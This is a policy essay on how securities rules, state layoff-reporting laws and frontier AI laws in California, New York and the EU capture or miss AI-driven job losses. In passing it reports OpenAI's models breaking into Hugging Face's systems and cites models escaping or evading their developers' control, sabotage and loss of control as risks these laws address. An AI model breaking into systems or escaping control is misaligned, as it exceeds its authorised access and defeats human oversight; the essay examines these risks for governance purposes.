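Most frontier developers now belong to listed companies. Google's parent and Meta have been listed for years. SpaceX, which owns xAI according to Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026), went public in June. OpenAI filed on 8 June, according to PitchBook (2026), and Parekh's late-October newsletter post *AI* (2026) put its listing in 2027. The public has no OpenAI prospectus yet. DeepSeek is private, and Tencent is listed in Hong Kong.

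Being listed has not made the older companies open about AI. Google, Meta and Alibaba all had shares on US exchanges when they scored zero for usage data in the Foundation Model Transparency Index. One possible explanation is that materiality depends on the whole company, so a fact that would be vital to investors in a small AI developer may be a detail for a large group that earns most of its money from advertising. Anthropic's prospectus is informative partly because Anthropic sells little except AI.

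### Governing AI through securities disclosure

Ilan Strauss, Tim O'Reilly, Sruly Rosenblat and Isobel Moure proposed in 2025 that the United States use securities disclosure to govern AI more generally. They modeled their proposal on the SEC's 2023 cybersecurity rules, which required a listed company to report a cyberattack within four business days of deciding that it was material. The company also had to describe each year how it managed cybersecurity risks and who on its board oversaw them. The attorney general could delay a report that would endanger national security or public safety.

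Under rules like these, an AI developer would explain each year how it tests and monitors its models, including those it uses only internally. It would also have to disclose a serious event, such as a model escaping its controls, within a few days. One advantage is that the SEC, its forms and its penalties already exist, and companies already pay lawyers and auditors to work with them. The duty also recurs, so a developer couldn't stop reporting unfavorable figures just when readers needed them.

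A recurring duty would fill a gap, because US law does not require listed companies to disclose every material fact as soon as they know it. Generally they may stay silent unless a rule requires a report, they are trading in their own shares, or silence would make an earlier statement misleading. Even if Anthropic had been listed in February 2026, it could probably have used Claude Mythos Preview internally for six weeks without telling anyone. A rule modelled on the one for cyberattacks would change this only if it counted the start of internal use as a reportable event.

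Rules for disclosing cyberattacks are a good model for disclosing accidents, which happen on a particular day. A four-day deadline would have made sense when OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face's systems in July 2026, although OpenAI was private and would have been exempt. Job losses have no such date. An insurer may stop replacing claims handlers who leave and have half as many two years later, without anything reportable happening on any one day. A numerical threshold can supply a date, as Anthropic's did in November. But Anthropic wrote that threshold itself, and if reaching it triggered a legal duty, the company would have a reason to set the next one higher.

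The more basic problem is that the law protects investors rather than workers. Suppose a new model leads insurers to dismiss 10,000 claims handlers, who each lose $50,000 in pay before finding other work, or $500 million in total. Only the part of that loss that the developer might have to pay matters to its shareholders. If there is a 10% chance that a government will make the developer pay half, the expected cost is 0.1 × 0.5 × $500 million, or $25 million. That is about 0.15% of Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter, and its lawyers could reasonably leave it out of the prospectus. For a developer with quarterly revenue of $200 million, $25 million would be 12.5% of revenue and very probably material.

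These numbers are invented, and courts do not apply a fixed percentage. But the example shows that, under this test, the largest developers can cause the most harm to workers before they have to disclose it.

Chakravorti proposes a second document, a "Public Risk Statement" about the costs that fall on people other than shareholders. It would cover matters such as who checks an AI system's work and whether they have the time and authority to overrule it. He maintains a register of AI harms that would supply some of the material. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so Delaware law already requires its directors to balance shareholders' interests with those of people its conduct affects, and to report periodically on how it has served them. But only shareholders with a large enough stake can sue to enforce that balance, which excludes people such as a dismissed claims handler. The Roosevelt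 Institute's *Policy Experts Discuss What Anthropic’s IPO Means for the Economy* (2026) also considers who gains from the listing and who bears the risks.

Congress could also require companies to disclose specific facts whether or not they matter to investors, as it has done with mine safety. Since 2010, mine operators that report to the SEC have had to include safety violations and deaths at their US mines in their financial reports. These records were already public elsewhere, so the rule only added another place where they appeared. *The Real Effects of Mandated Information on Social Responsibility in Financial Reports* (Hans Christensen, Eric Floyd, Lisa Yao Liu and Mark Maffett, 2017) found that citations for violations at the affected mines fell by 11%, injuries by 13% and labour productivity by about 0.9%, relative to mines whose owners did not report to the SEC.

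This is the best evidence that securities disclosure can help workers, but it applies less well to AI developers. A mine operator knows about every injury at its mines and can prevent many of them, whereas an AI developer does not know whom its customers dismiss and has little control over those decisions. Congress could make AI developers report what they do know, such as use by industry and type of task. For information about the jobs themselves, it would do better to require disclosure from listed employers.

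## New York's layoff checkbox and the laws that followed it

In 2025 New York became the first US state to ask employers whether automation had contributed to their layoffs. The state requires employers to file a WARN notice at least 90 days before a mass layoff or plant closure (Bloomberg Law, *New York State Seeks Data on Layoffs Tied to AI*, 2025). The rule applies to private businesses with 50 or more full-time employees in the state (Gutstein and Uddin, *New York Amends WARN Act to Require Disclosure of AI-Related Layoffs*, 2025). Since March 2025 the notice form has included a checkbox for "technological innovation or automation", and an employer that ticks it is supposed to name the technology.

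In almost a year, no employer ticked the checkbox. Government Technology's *How many companies in N.Y. have reported replacing employees with AI?* puts the total at more than 750 notices from 162 employers, affecting nearly 28,300 workers. The employers included Amazon, Goldman Sachs and Morgan Stanley, and HR Grapevine's *WARN filings* (2026) notes that all three had talked about adopting AI. On 3 December 2026, Giella's *These states require companies to admit AI is taking your job* (2026) still had no later result to report.

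### A second count

Challenger, Gray & Christmas, a firm that helps dismissed workers find new jobs, keeps a monthly tally of the job cuts US employers announce and the reasons they give. From January to November 2026, employers blamed AI for 142,393 cuts (Giella), or 21% of the 692,510 cuts they announced (Blumenfeld, 2026, *Challenger Report*). In the same months of 2025, they blamed AI for 54,694 of 1,170,821 cuts, or 4.7%.

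If New York's employers had blamed AI as often as employers nationally did in 2025, their notices would have attributed about 1,320 of the 28,300 layoffs to it. This is probably an underestimate, because New York's rule covers only private employers, while the national total for 2025 included nearly 300,000 government jobs, judging from the 92% fall that Blumenfeld reports for 2026. If the government blamed none of its cuts on AI, excluding them raises the national share to about 6.3% and the New York figure to about 1,800. At the 2026 share of 21%, the New York figure would be about 5,800, so the checkbox's second year will be a stronger test than its first.

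Part of the gap exists because a WARN notice covers particular people who will lose their jobs within months, while an announcement may cover a plan that takes years. In November, Procter & Gamble said it would shrink its product-supply workforce by 20% to 30% by 2030. That month consumer products companies announced 16,807 cuts, their highest monthly total since at least 2012, and Ohio, where Procter & Gamble has its headquarters, had more cuts than any other state. Challenger apparently counted much of the plan at once. If the company meets that target partly by not replacing retirees, some of those cuts will never lead to a WARN notice.

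A few large announcements can also change the tally substantially. The total was 112,713 in mid-October, according to Human Resources Director's *AI blamed for 112,713 job cuts* (2026), and grew by nearly 30,000 by the end of November. Andy Challenger, the firm's chief revenue officer, told Giella that consumer products makers and insurers, not just technology companies, were now citing AI. Insurers announced 5,711 cuts in November, their most in any month on record, although AI was not necessarily the reason for all of them.

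### Why employers give different answers

An employer has several reasons to leave the box empty. Before the checkbox existed, Bloomberg Government's *AI's Power to Replace Workers Faces New Scrutiny, Starting in NY* (2025) warned that companies might be reluctant to admit AI's role. An admission could upset the remaining staff and attract reporters and unions. National Law Review's *New York WARN Act* (2026) explains that New York changed the form but not the statute behind it. Employers may therefore also be unsure whether they have to answer, what counts as automation, and whether AI must be the only cause. A cautious lawyer would probably advise a client to cite economic conditions or a lost contract, which may also be true.

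Investors are more receptive to hearing that AI caused layoffs. Layoffs can suggest that sales are falling, but replacing staff with AI sounds as if it will raise profits, so companies have a reason to exaggerate AI's role. Human Resources Director reports that Challenger's firm and the labour-data company Lightcast want an employer's plan to name the work that AI changes. This is a sensible test, because a company that only wants to sound modern will find it hard to say which tasks its software has taken over.

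The true number of AI layoffs in the first year of New York's checkbox could therefore be anywhere from zero to well above 1,800. It could exceed 1,800 because employers can lay people off over AI without telling the state or their investors.

Even an honest employer may not know whether to check the box. Suppose an insurer with 250 claims handlers loses a contract that brought in a fifth of its claims. At the same time, it buys an AI system that lets each handler settle 25% more claims. It now needs 250 × 0.8 / 1.25 = 160 handlers, so it dismisses 90.

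If the insurer works out the effect of the lost contract first, the contract accounts for 50 dismissals and AI for the other 40. If it starts with AI, AI accounts for 50 and the contract for 40. Both calculations are correct, so the insurer could truthfully tell the state that it had lost a big contract and tell its shareholders that AI had made the department more efficient.

It could also get to 160 without dismissing anyone. If 30 handlers leave every year, it only has to stop replacing them for three years. It would not have to file a WARN notice or announce anything, so neither count would include the 90 jobs. This is a serious omission, because the employment gap for young workers in the payroll research also opened mainly through reduced hiring.

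### Later laws and bills

Several later measures are meant to get better answers. They differ most in how large a role AI must have played before an employer has to report it.

| Measure | Status in early December 2026 | Who reports | AI's part in the job losses | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New York's checkbox | In use since March 2025 | Private employers with 50 or more full-time staff in the state, before a mass layoff | "Contributed" | None specific to the question |
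| California's SB 951 | Signed; in force from January 2027 | Employers closing or moving a site with 75 or more people, or laying off at least 50 there | "In whole or in substantial part" | Up to $500 a day for failing to give notice |
| New York's AI Labor Information Act | Passed by the legislature; no sign of the governor's signature | Listed companies, and businesses with more than 50 people, that do business in the state | "In full or in part" | Up to $500 a day, waived or reduced if the business complies within 90 days |
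| Federal AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act | Bill in both houses of Congress | Major companies and federal agencies | "AI-related" | None in the sponsors' summary |
| Federal AI DATA Act | Senate proposal | Firms and people who answer government surveys | Depends on the survey questions | None in the sponsor's summary |

Since October, Connecticut has also required employers to say in their WARN notices whether the layoffs are connected to AI or other technology, according to Giella.

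### California's SB 951

Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 951 on 30 September 2026. The text, available in GovBuddy's *SB 951* (2026), adds to the notice that employers must already give 60 days before a mass layoff. If AI or other automation caused the layoff "in whole or in substantial part", the employer must write at the top that the notice is for a "technology displacement". It must then give the number of jobs, the occupations and workplaces, the functions it will automate and the type of AI system. The state's Employment Development Department has to publish summaries of these notices, including a statewide one every quarter. (Giella gives July 2027 as the starting date, but the law sets no date of its own, and California laws normally take effect on the next 1 January.)

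The legislature changed the causation standard twice. An early version covered job cuts that AI had caused "in whole or primarily", according to Ogletree Deakins, and applied to as few as 25 workers. By late June the bill covered only layoffs of 50 or more workers that AI had caused "in whole", according to Thomson Reuters (2026). Hardly any employer would have had to report under that wording. The insurer in the example could have cited its lost contract without mentioning AI. Under the final wording it would probably have to report, since AI accounts for about half of the dismissals. But the law does not define "substantial", and an employer that puts AI's share at a fifth could argue either way.

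The bill lost its most ambitious part before it became law. CalMatters' *SB 951* (2026), which tracks the bill's versions, shows that an earlier one would have required employers to notify the state when they stopped hiring for a job because of AI, or pay up to $500 a day. According to an analysis by the California Legislature, the notice would have included the job's functions, the type of AI system and who had developed or sold it, the reason for using it, and whether the company had created other jobs. The final law replaced this notice with a single study of AI's effects on hiring, due by 1 January 2028.

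The study's definition of a hiring halt is also narrow, covering only the permanent end of hiring for an occupation or position. An insurer that cut its annual intake of trainee claims handlers from 30 to 5 would not meet it.

SB 951 is still better than New York's checkbox. The requirement is in the statute, the employer has to describe the work that AI will take over, and the public will see regular totals. However, the employer still decides whether AI's part was substantial, and if it decides that it wasn't, it files an ordinary notice. Littler's *California Amends its WARN Act (Again)* notes that the law leaves the existing penalties unchanged, and those punish employers for failing to give notice. It is less clear what would happen to an employer that gave notice on time but left out AI's role. A compulsory yes-or-no question would help, because an employer that wanted to hide that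 role would have to make a false statement instead of saying nothing.

### New York's AI Labor Information Act

New York's legislature has passed a bill that does not depend on layoffs. Under the AI Labor Information Act, businesses would report to the state's labour department by 1 March each year on the previous calendar year. New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the labor law* (2026) sets out three estimates that they would have to give:

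- employees who lost their jobs or some of their hours because of AI
- employees whom the business hired, or gave more hours, because of AI
- positions "previously filled" that the business decided not to fill because of AI

The third estimate would fill the largest gap in both existing counts. The insurer that let its claims department shrink for three years would have to report about 30 unfilled jobs a year. But the words "previously filled" exclude jobs that never existed, such as the 500 programming jobs the AI developer in an earlier example decided not to create.

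The phrase "in full or in part" also leaves unclear how many layoffs a company should report. The insurer that dismissed 90 people could report all 90, because AI played a part in the decision to cut its department to 160 people, or it could report 40 or 50, depending on how it calculated AI's share. If some companies report every job that AI affected and others only AI's share, the state's total will mean very little. The department could prevent this by giving a worked example on the standard form, which the bill requires it to design.

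Businesses would also have to describe what they use AI for, how often and for how long, who oversees it and how they protect sensitive data. The department would publish totals by industry, region and size of business within 120 days of the deadline.

The bill does not require the fifty people to work in New York, or limit the estimates to jobs there. A company in Ohio with 60 employees and a few customers in Buffalo might have to report on its whole workforce. The governor's labour department would need to settle this too, or New York's figures would include jobs lost in other states.

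The legislature finished passing the bill on 4 June, according to Bloomberg Law's *New York Moves Toward Mandate on Disclosing AI Impact in Hiring* (2026). On 27 August its sponsors and several unions called on Governor Hochul to sign it, in statements published in the New York State Senate's *Hinchey, Bronson, Labor Coalition Call for Signing of AI Labor Information Act* (2026). *New York lawmakers push Hochul to act on AI workforce legislation* (2026) reported that she had not signed it by 4 September. Giella's December survey of state rules mentions the checkbox but not the Act. If Hochul signs the bill, the first reports will be due on 1 March 2027, according to Thompson Coburn's *New York Legislature Passes AI Workforce Impact Disclosure Bill*.

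Another New York bill, the automation displacement protection act, goes much further. According to National Law Review, employers with 50 or more full-time staff would have to warn workers before AI eliminated their jobs or cut total working time by a quarter or more. They would also have to identify the supplier of the AI system, then keep the affected workers on, pay them or retrain them for 90 days. Wilful violations could cost up to $10,000 a day. These duties would protect workers more than a report would, but they would also make it much more expensive for employers to admit that AI caused a layoff, giving them a stronger reason to blame another cause.

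### Federal bills and surveys

The AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act, which Senators Mark Warner and Josh Hawley announced in November 2025, would create a national reporting requirement for employers. Major companies and federal agencies would report every quarter on layoffs and other effects of AI on jobs. The Labor Department would publish the results, according to *Warner, Hawley to Introduce Bipartisan Legislation to Track Number of Jobs Lost* (2025), from Warner's office. Two Democrats and a Republican introduced a House version in June 2026. Like Warner's Workforce Transparency Act, the bill will lapse in early January unless it becomes law.

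Quarterly reports would be more timely than New York's annual ones, and a national bill would avoid the question of which state a job belongs to. But companies would still have to decide for themselves which layoffs were "AI-related".

Senator Mark Kelly's AI DATA Act, like the proposed AWARE Act, would rely on government surveys. The Census Bureau would ask businesses every quarter for ten years about their use of AI and its effects on their workforce, according to *The Artificial Intelligence Data Authorization and Transparency (AI DATA) Act of 2026* (2026), from Kelly's office. The bill would also give a firm legal basis to three existing surveys, including the Job Openings and Labor Turnover Survey (JOLTS), which counts vacancies, hires and departures. The Labor and Commerce departments would combine the results in a yearly report.

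The statistical agencies could collect some of this information without a new law. In March 2026 nine senators, including Warner, Hawley and Kelly, wrote to the agencies asking for more data on AI and jobs. Their letter, reproduced in *Bipartisan Senators Push for Better Federal Data on AI's Impact* (Office of Senator Mark Warner, 2026), recommends that the Job Openings and Labor Turnover Survey (JOLTS) record the occupations and wages of new hires and departing workers. It also recommends asking how many hires, job postings and layoffs are directly related to AI.

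The first of these recommendations is the better one. An employer knows how many claims handlers it hired last month, but has to guess how many more it would have hired without AI. Statisticians can estimate that number by comparing firms. Suppose insurers that use AI heavily cut their claims staff by 20% in two years, while similar insurers that barely use it cut theirs by 5%. The difference of 15 percentage points is a first estimate of AI's effect, and it doesn't require any employer to admit that AI caused its cuts. The estimate may be too high, because struggling insurers may be quicker both to buy AI and to cut staff.

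Employers also have less reason to mislead a survey, because the agency keeps each firm's answers confidential.

### Objections to the reporting laws

Employers' main objections concern cost and vagueness. State senator George Borrello, who voted against the AI Labor Information Act, raised both in the debate. He called the bill "very onerous" because of the $500 daily fine, and asked how anyone could know whether AI had affected a job. He gave the example of a business owner who uses ChatGPT for advertising instead of hiring someone, as quoted in The Post-Journal's *Legislature passes AI reporting requirement* (2026). He thought the labour department should run a survey if it wanted this information.

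The fine is a weaker objection to the bill than it sounds, because a business that files within 90 days of a warning would have the penalty waived or reduced. One that ignored the law for a whole year could owe $182,500, which would badly hurt a firm of 51 people but is trivial for a large bank. The bill sets no separate penalty for a careless estimate, so the firms that take the most care over their answers would bear most of the cost of complying.

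The objection to the paperwork is stronger, at least for the second half of the report. A personnel department can fairly easily find out how many people left and which vacancies the company closed. It is much harder to describe how often and for how long everyone uses AI when staff use chatbots all day, and that information would be less help to a state planning retraining. The legislature could drop most of the second half without losing the figures on jobs.

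Government also has costs, but they are small. California's Employment Development Department expected an earlier, broader version of SB 951 to cost it $1.8 million upfront and at least $400,000 a year, according to the California Senate Appropriations Committee's *SB 951 (Reyes)* (2026).

New York's bill answers part of Borrello's question about ChatGPT. The owner would have nothing to report if nobody had ever held the advertising job, but if an employee had left and the owner used ChatGPT instead of hiring a replacement, that would count as an unfilled position. Cases with several causes, like the insurer's, are harder. The bill requires only estimates, which protects employers who do their best but does not make the estimates comparable.

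Borrello's preference for a survey is reasonable if the aim is a statewide figure. If 10% of businesses had cut jobs because of AI, a random sample of 2,000 would normally give an estimate within about 1.3 percentage points of that figure, and it would cost far less than collecting reports from every covered business. A sample is much less useful for finding a town whose largest office is about to close, so officials also need individual notices like California's, which go to the local workforce board as well as the state.

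### When the information arrives

Bloomberg Law reports that supporters of the New York bill want "real-time data", but the bill would not provide it. If a company decided in January 2027 not to replace a claims handler, the public would not see that job in the state's totals until late June 2028, almost 18 months later.

The earlier invented example shows the harm such delays cause. In it, insurers dismiss 1,000 claims handlers a month starting in month 24, and the government needs 22 months to prepare support.

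| What prompts the government to start preparing | Month it starts | Month support is ready | Jobs already lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| The developer's disclosure at the start of internal use | 0 | 22 | 0 |
| The model's release | 6 | 28 | 4,000 |
| The first layoff notices, 60 days ahead | 22 | 44 | 20,000 |
| New York's annual report | 31 to 42 | 53 to 64 | 29,000 to 40,000 |

The range in the last row depends on whether the dismissals begin in December, just before the reporting year ends, or in January. Even California's 60 days' notice is far too short to set up a new programme, although it may be enough for an existing one to send advisers to the workplace.

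A drop in hiring can give an earlier sign. Before dismissing anyone, insurers would probably stop replacing people who left. If they stopped in month 12 and a monthly survey detected the change two months later, support would be ready in month 36, after 12,000 people had lost their jobs. That is still late, but much better than waiting for layoff notices. This is a good reason to add occupations to JOLTS, and to regret that California dropped its notice of hiring halts.

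Employers' reports are more useful for the next wave of automation than for the one they describe. Combined with developers' disclosures, they would let officials measure the adoption lag, which was an assumption in the example. If the first layoff notices for claims handlers came 18 months after the model's release, officials could use that figure as a starting point for estimating how long underwriters have once a model can do their work.

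To measure the lag between an AI system's release and a layoff, officials need to know which system the employer used. New York's form has a space for the technology's name, but no employer has yet had to fill it in. California will collect only the type of system, so an employer could write "generative AI" without saying whether it used a new model or one that had been on sale for two years.

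## Frontier AI laws in California, New York and the European Union

A layoff notice describes a decision an employer has already made. AI developers have earlier information. Since January 2026, California has required the largest of them to report regularly to the state on models they use internally. New York will do the same from January 2027, and the European Union has similar rules. All these rules are about disasters, so the disclosures contain very little about jobs.

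In a hypothetical case, a large developer finds that an unreleased model can do most of the work of payroll and billing clerks, an occupation with one million workers. The developer's own finance department already relies on the model, and the company plans to release it in six months. California's law would not require the company to tell anyone before the release that the model can do the clerks' work.

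### The reasoning of the California report

In September 2024 Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, state senator Scott Wiener's bill to make developers take precautions against catastrophes. Newsom then asked three academics how California should govern frontier AI. They published the California Report on Frontier AI Policy in June 2025, summing up their approach as "trust but verify".

Bommasani and colleagues argued that a government should not wait for harm before it acts, because evidence can also come from simulations, adversarial testing and the history of other industries. Early choices are also hard to reverse, as the development of the internet showed. Companies often know more than the public about the dangers of their products, as tobacco companies did about smoking. The paper concluded that a government should make AI companies publish what they know and let outsiders check it.

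The report recommended legal protection for whistleblowers and outside evaluators, and a system for reporting harm after a model's release. It also advised lawmakers to choose thresholds that fit a law's purpose. A threshold can depend, for example, on the computing power used to train a model or on how many people use it.

Nearly all of this reasoning applies equally to jobs. *California's New Roadmap for Frontier AI Policy*, a summary by the law firm Farella Braun + Martel, lists job displacement among the risks the report mentions. But Newsom had asked about governing frontier models, and the academics took this to exclude the future of work.

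### What SB 53 requires

Newsom signed Wiener's narrower bill, SB 53, on 29 September 2025. It applies to general-purpose models trained with more than 10^26 calculations, counting those used in any later fine-tuning (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). Anyone who trains such a model, or starts to, is a frontier developer. Most of the duties apply only to large frontier developers, those with revenue above $500 million in the previous year.

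A large developer must publish a safety framework and follow it. The framework must explain how the company decides whether a model is dangerous, which safeguards it applies, how it uses outside evaluators and how it manages risks from internal use. The company sets its own danger thresholds, but the state can fine it for breaking its framework, which makes previously voluntary promises enforceable. The company must review the framework every year and publish any important change, with the reasons for it, within 30 days.

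A developer must publish a transparency report before or when it releases a new model, with basic facts such as the model's intended uses and any restrictions. Large developers must also summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk and the role of outside evaluators. A system card can serve as this report.

Large developers must send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models. They do this every three months, or on another "reasonable schedule" that they choose. The office must keep the summaries confidential, and the public cannot obtain them through a records request.

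Developers must report a "critical safety incident" to the same office within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must alert a suitable authority within 24 hours.

Companies may redact the documents they publish to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They must describe what kind of information they removed and why, as far as they safely can, and keep the unredacted version for five years. This rule is stricter than the arrangement for METR's study of Anthropic because the state's lawyers can demand the unredacted version.

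The act forbids retaliation against employees who report a violation of the act or a danger to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk. It protects only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. In *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, Winshell (2025) criticised late amendments for narrowing the group so much. Other employees have to rely on California's general whistleblower law.

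Only the attorney general can sue for fines, which can reach $1 million per violation. Anthropic took in that much revenue about every eight minutes in the third quarter of 2026. According to an analysis by the California Assembly, legislators had weakened the bill to satisfy opponents. They cut the maximum fine from $10 million, made the internal-use assessments confidential, raised the revenue threshold from $100 million and dropped independent audits that would have started in 2030.

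### Can job loss be a catastrophic risk?

Most of SB 53 depends on its definition of catastrophic risk, which has several parts. The first requires a "foreseeable and material" risk that the developer's work will materially contribute to the harm. The clerks' case meets this part because a company that has tested its model on payroll work can foresee that employers will use it to replace clerks.

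The harm must also include death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in damage to or loss of property. If employers dismiss 100,000 of the clerks and each loses $50,000 in pay before finding other work, the total is $5 billion, but lost pay is probably not lost property. The law includes "intangible property", and US courts treat some secure government jobs as property. But most private employers in the United States can dismiss people at any time, so their employees have no right to future wages.

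The clerks' case might instead reach the threshold for deaths. In *Job Displacement and Mortality* (2009), Daniel Sullivan and Till von Wachter found that death rates among long-serving male workers in Pennsylvania rose by 50% to 100% in the year after they lost their jobs in a mass layoff. Today's clerks differ from those workers of the 1970s and 1980s, but if 300 of the 100,000 clerks (0.3%) would normally die in a year, even a 20% rise would mean 60 additional deaths.

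The rest of the definition rules the case out. The harm must arise from "a single incident", whereas thousands of employers would dismiss the clerks over several years. And in that incident, the model must do one of three things:

- give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carry out a cyberattack, or commit what would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, without meaningful human supervision
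- evade the control of its developer or user

A model that prepares a payroll correctly at an employer's request does none of these. Job loss therefore cannot count as a catastrophic risk under California's law, however many people it affects. The law also does not treat falls in share prices as property damage, so a collapse in the value of every payroll company would not count either.

| Part of SB 53 | When it applies | What it would reveal about the clerks |
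|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | At all times | Nothing, since it covers only catastrophic risk |
| Transparency report | At release | Perhaps payroll and billing, as intended uses |
| Summary of internal-use risk | Every three months, or on the developer's own schedule | Nothing, unless the work also creates a catastrophic risk |
| Incident report | Within 15 days of discovery | Nothing |
| Ban on misleading statements | Whenever the company describes its catastrophic risks or its compliance with its framework | Nothing; a false denial about jobs would not break this rule |
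| Whistleblower protection | When a covered employee reports a catastrophic danger or a violation | Nothing; the act would not protect an employee who reported the finding |

The clerks' work might appear only under intended uses, where a developer could comply by writing "office tasks". The developer would also publish the report only at release, when the company would be advertising the model anyway.

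The quarterly summary might mention payroll work in passing, for example to explain why the model has access to the company's bank accounts. That would not help a labour ministry, because the clause that lets the state pass reports to other agencies covers incident reports and whistleblowers' reports but not these summaries. Within the Office of Emergency Services, only staff with a specific need to know may read the summaries.

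### New York's RAISE Act

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act will apply from 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 after agreeing on amendments with the legislature, and signed those amendments on 27 March 2026. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) explains that they bring the act closer to California's law and let the state's Department of Financial Services write detailed rules and enforce them. The act caps fines at $1 million per violation, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*.

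Kwon and Casper list the main differences between New York's act and California's. New York will require developers to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours instead of 15 days. Large developers will have to register with the state and renew every two years, so officials will know which companies the act covers. But the act does not protect whistleblowers, and it covers only models that companies develop, deploy or operate at least partly in New York.

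In December 2026 the developer in the example would have no duty under the act. From January it would have to register and send New York a confidential summary of the risks of internal use every quarter, but neither duty would require it to mention the clerks. The original bill would not have helped the clerks either, because the harm had to come from a weapon or from conduct resembling a crime, although the bill did measure damage to "rights in money or property", which is closer to lost wages.

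This is a missed opportunity, because the Department of Financial Services also supervises New York's banks and insurers. If a developer told the department that a model could settle disputed insurance claims, the department could ask insurers how soon they planned to use the model. Illinois has also passed a frontier AI law, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

### The European route

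The EU's AI Act has applied to general-purpose models since August 2025. It presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 calculations, a tenth of California's threshold, has capabilities that could cause systemic risk. The provider (the company that puts the model on the EU market) then has additional duties. The Code of Practice, published in July 2025, sets out one way to meet them. Signing is voluntary. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the full code, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign. A company that has not signed must show in another way that it complies with the act.

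| Who receives it | What the provider supplies |
|---|---|
| The public | A summary of the training data and, where needed to assess or reduce systemic risk, summaries of the safety framework and the model report |
| Companies that build on the model | Technical information about what it can and cannot do |
| The EU's AI Office, in confidence | The full safety framework, a detailed model report and reports of serious incidents; further technical documents on request |

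The AI Office, part of the European Commission, has been able to enforce these rules since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, test a model itself, and require a provider to reduce a risk or withdraw the model. The Commission can fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of $20 billion, the maximum is $600 million, 600 times California's limit for a single violation.

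In the clerks' case, the provider's first duty would be to notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that the model has passed or will pass the computing threshold. The Commission might therefore know about the model months before its release. But the notice covers computing power and general capability, and the company would not have to mention payroll work.

The developer would then use the model internally, and it is less certain whether the act covers this. The rules for general-purpose models refer to placing a model on the market. However, Kwon and Casper point to a passage in the act's preamble under which a model counts as on the market once its provider builds it into an AI system and puts that system into service, even for the provider's own use. This would probably cover the finance department's payroll system if the department is in the EU, but that is much less clear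 if all the staff who use the system are in San Francisco.

Even if the act covers internal use, a provider has to give the AI Office the most detailed document, its model report, only when it places the model on the market. Until then, the AI Office would mainly see the safety framework, which describes the company's methods in general terms.

The clerks' case would not count as a serious incident either. Under the act, serious incidents are events such as deaths, serious damage to health, property or the environment, and breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights. Lawfully making clerks redundant does not cause any of these.

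### Can job loss be a systemic risk?

The European definition could cover job loss more easily than California's. A systemic risk must be specific to the most capable models, have a significant impact on the EU market and be able to spread widely through products built on those models. The impact can come from foreseeable negative effects on "society as a whole". The definition does not require a death, a single incident or any misbehaviour by the model.

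A model that put hundreds of thousands of clerks out of work within two years could meet it. The Code also describes features that make a risk more likely to be systemic, and two fit mass automation well: the harm can happen faster than people can respond, and it may be hard to reverse.

In practice, the Code focuses on risks other than job losses. Signatories must assess four: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of control; and harmful manipulation. They must also look for others, and an appendix suggests areas to consider, including economic security. But European officials usually use that phrase to mean dependence on foreign suppliers and the theft of technology, not unemployment. A company could consider job losses, decide that they are an ordinary effect of a useful product, and leave them out of its model report.

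The AI Office could disagree and regard sudden mass unemployment as a systemic risk. It could then ask about the clerks, because it may demand information to investigate such risks. A company would probably challenge the demand in court, arguing that the act treats systemic risks as something providers must reduce, and that a provider cannot make a payroll model less of a threat to clerks without making it worse at payroll. Job loss could be a systemic risk under the text of the act, but a labour ministry should not rely on the AI Office to treat it as one.

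### Gaps in the coverage of internal use

These laws have weaknesses when a company keeps a model in-house, even for the disasters the laws are meant to cover. Kwon and Casper describe three kinds of gap in the rules as they stood in January 2026.

The laws do not clearly define which internal uses they cover. SB 53 and New York's act both require a company's framework to describe how it reviews its safeguards before it uses a model "extensively" inside the company. Neither law defines "extensively", which could refer to the number of employees using the model, the hours of use, or how much the company relies on the results. The developer in the example could regard using the model throughout its finance department as a trial rather than extensive use.

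Internal models change continuously, which creates a second gap. Suppose a company assesses a model in January, then trains it a little more every day in February and connects it to new tools. By March its abilities may be very different, but the company may have judged each change too small to report. The quarterly summary then describes the model at only one point in its development. The European Code requires an update when capabilities change materially, but the company decides which changes are material.

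Regulators also cannot easily discover what developers don't disclose. A proposed federal law, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, would let the Energy Department demand a developer's code, training data and model, but officials would first have to know that the company had a model worth examining. New York's register will identify the developers but not their internal models. By contrast, the US nuclear regulator keeps inspectors at power plants who have direct access to monitoring data.

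Kwon and Casper discuss possible remedies without endorsing any. A duty could begin when a company relies on a model for important work, whatever the company calls that use. This would cover the finance department in the example, but regulators would find it hard to check. The duty could instead begin when internal use of a model exceeds a set amount of computing power, which is easier to check but a poorer guide to danger.

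The first remedy would also suit economic policy. The moment when a company starts to rely on a model for its own payroll is a better sign of what other employers will do than a test score, because the company is risking its own money. The reports would still have to go to someone concerned with employment, and that would take a separate change in the law. (The proposals by Charnock and colleagues on internal models would provide more detail about usage.)

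### The first year of SB 53

The first compliance documents appeared around the time the law took effect. In December 2025 Anthropic published a Frontier Compliance Framework covering cyberattacks, weapons, sabotage by AI and loss of control. Neither it nor OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework covers job loss, and the law gives the companies no reason to add it.

Whether a developer has followed its framework can depend on the wording, as an early dispute showed. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of releasing its model GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that OpenAI's own framework required. OpenAI replied that those safeguards were only for models that could also work autonomously for long periods. Because OpenAI had written the framework, it could also clarify the wording in the next version.

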